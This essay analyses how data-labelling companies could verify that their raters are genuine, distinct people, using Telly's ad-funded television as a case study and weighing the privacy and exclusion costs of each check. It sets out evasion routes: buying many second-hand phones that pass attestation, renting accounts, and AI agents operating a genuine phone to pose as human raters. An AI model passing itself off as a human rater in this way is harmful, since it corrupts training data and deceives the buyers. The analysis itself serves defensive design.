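A company that supplied raters with devices would need a way to pay for them. Telly values each of its televisions at about $1,000, though *Telly on verge of exiting the pilot stage* (Baumgartner, 2024) found ordinary 55-inch sets on sale for $260 to $300. Techdirt quotes an estimate that Telly earns about $52 per set each month from advertising. At that rate, recovering $1,000 would take about 19 months, before any running costs. A company with no advertising income would have to recover the money from labels alone or choose a much cheaper device.

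Giving away the device also removes the expense of buying one for each false identity. In the break-even formula, $K$ falls to the cost of getting past the sign-up checks, and the fraudster gains a television as well as the income. Baumgartner reports that Telly allows one set per household and uses a credit card to verify identity. Those rules would have to deter false identities, as the price of a phone does elsewhere.

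The households aren't a random sample either, because they applied. Telly's *Breakthrough people-sensing tech counts viewers that actually saw your campaign* says they match the US Census on key ethnic and demographic measures, but also have higher incomes, more education and more young adults than the country as a whole. The page is an advertisement, and those differences appeal to advertisers, but they would bias a dataset meant to represent everyone.

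Unlike an ordinary television, Telly has a sensor that can detect how many people are in the room and whether someone has left. But if three people are on the sofa and one presses a button to choose answer A, the company can't tell from the count whose preference it has recorded.

### Ways round a genuine device

If phones are cheap, a fraudster can buy many of them instead of breaking their security. Suppose someone buys 100 second-hand phones at $30 each, and all of them pass attestation. At four tasks a month on one panel, the phones earn $580 a month after the cost of running the agents, enough to repay the $3,000 in a little over five months. On ten such panels, repayment would take about two weeks.

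The buyer can make this more expensive by requiring Android's stronger verdict, which old phones often fail because they no longer get security updates. But this would also exclude honest people with old phones, particularly in poorer countries. A shared location and internet connection might be a better clue that 100 phones are on one shelf, but software can disguise both, and students' phones in a dormitory share them too.

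Attestation makes some account rentals harder. Apple's keys stay on the phone and don't sync to the owner's other devices, so a renter in another country needs the phone itself or a way to control it remotely, not just a password. This protection disappears if the buyer lets people register a new phone without further checks, but a buyer who refuses new phones will lock out raters who lose or break theirs. Asking for another live face check when a rater changes phones is a reasonable compromise.

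Shared devices are harder to handle because sharing is often innocent. In many homes, several people use one phone or television. Allowing only one rater per device excludes the others, but allowing several lets one person pose as multiple raters. For apps with accounts, Apple recommends a separate key for each user, which keeps their records separate but doesn't verify that they are different people. A personhood credential would help more, provided each person used their own.

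AI agents can also run on the genuine device. An agent that reads the screen and taps the buttons doesn't have to alter the app, so the phone signs the agent's choices as it would a person's. Some security services check for other software that can read or control the screen, but blocking all of it would exclude people who rely on accessibility tools, many of which need the same permissions. If the phone comes with an assistant that can operate apps, the agent is part of the genuine device.

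A rater who consults a chatbot on a second phone passes all of these checks. Even a face check every few minutes wouldn't detect this unless the camera also captured the second phone.

### Who is left out and what the household gives up

Each of these methods excludes people who could have given good labels. Telly's identity check shuts out anyone without a credit card. Some people don't own a device that supports attestation, and some don't have the documents an identity check requires. Others may refuse an iris scan, even if the system never reveals their name. The people a buyer loses this way may be poorer, older or more worried about surveillance than those who remain, and they may prefer different answers to questions about poverty, old age or surveillance.

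These methods differ greatly in how much they reveal about the rater. An attestation can verify a phone without revealing its owner's name to the buyer, although the buyer can still link all the labels made with the same key. Personhood credentials are designed to reveal even less. An identity document gives the platform a name, a face and usually a date of birth, and a leak could connect these to the rater's opinions.

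Devices designed to identify who is in the room collect the most data. To get a Telly television, people fill in a profile with 126 pieces of information, including their income and ethnic group. If they refuse to let the company use their data, they have to return the television. The set also has a camera. Since September 2026, advertisers have been able to automatically buy space on the Telly's second screen using households' survey answers and viewing data, according to Novaknown's *Your Free TV Knows Your Insurance Provider* (2026).

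The person who signs up can't easily consent for the children and guests who may sit in front of the same sensor. IAPP's *Free smart TV startup's privacy notice comes with strings attached* reports that Telly accidentally published an annotated draft of its privacy notice, which raised doubts about whether the company would delete data on children under 13. Côté (2026), in *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, found that opting out of tracking on ordinary televisions was harder than it should be.

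A labelling company could collect far less data than Telly does. It doesn't need to know what a family watches or who insures their car, and it could run a face check on the rater's phone and receive only the result. But to detect a second screen, it would need to see the rater's hands and surroundings, perhaps for hours each week.
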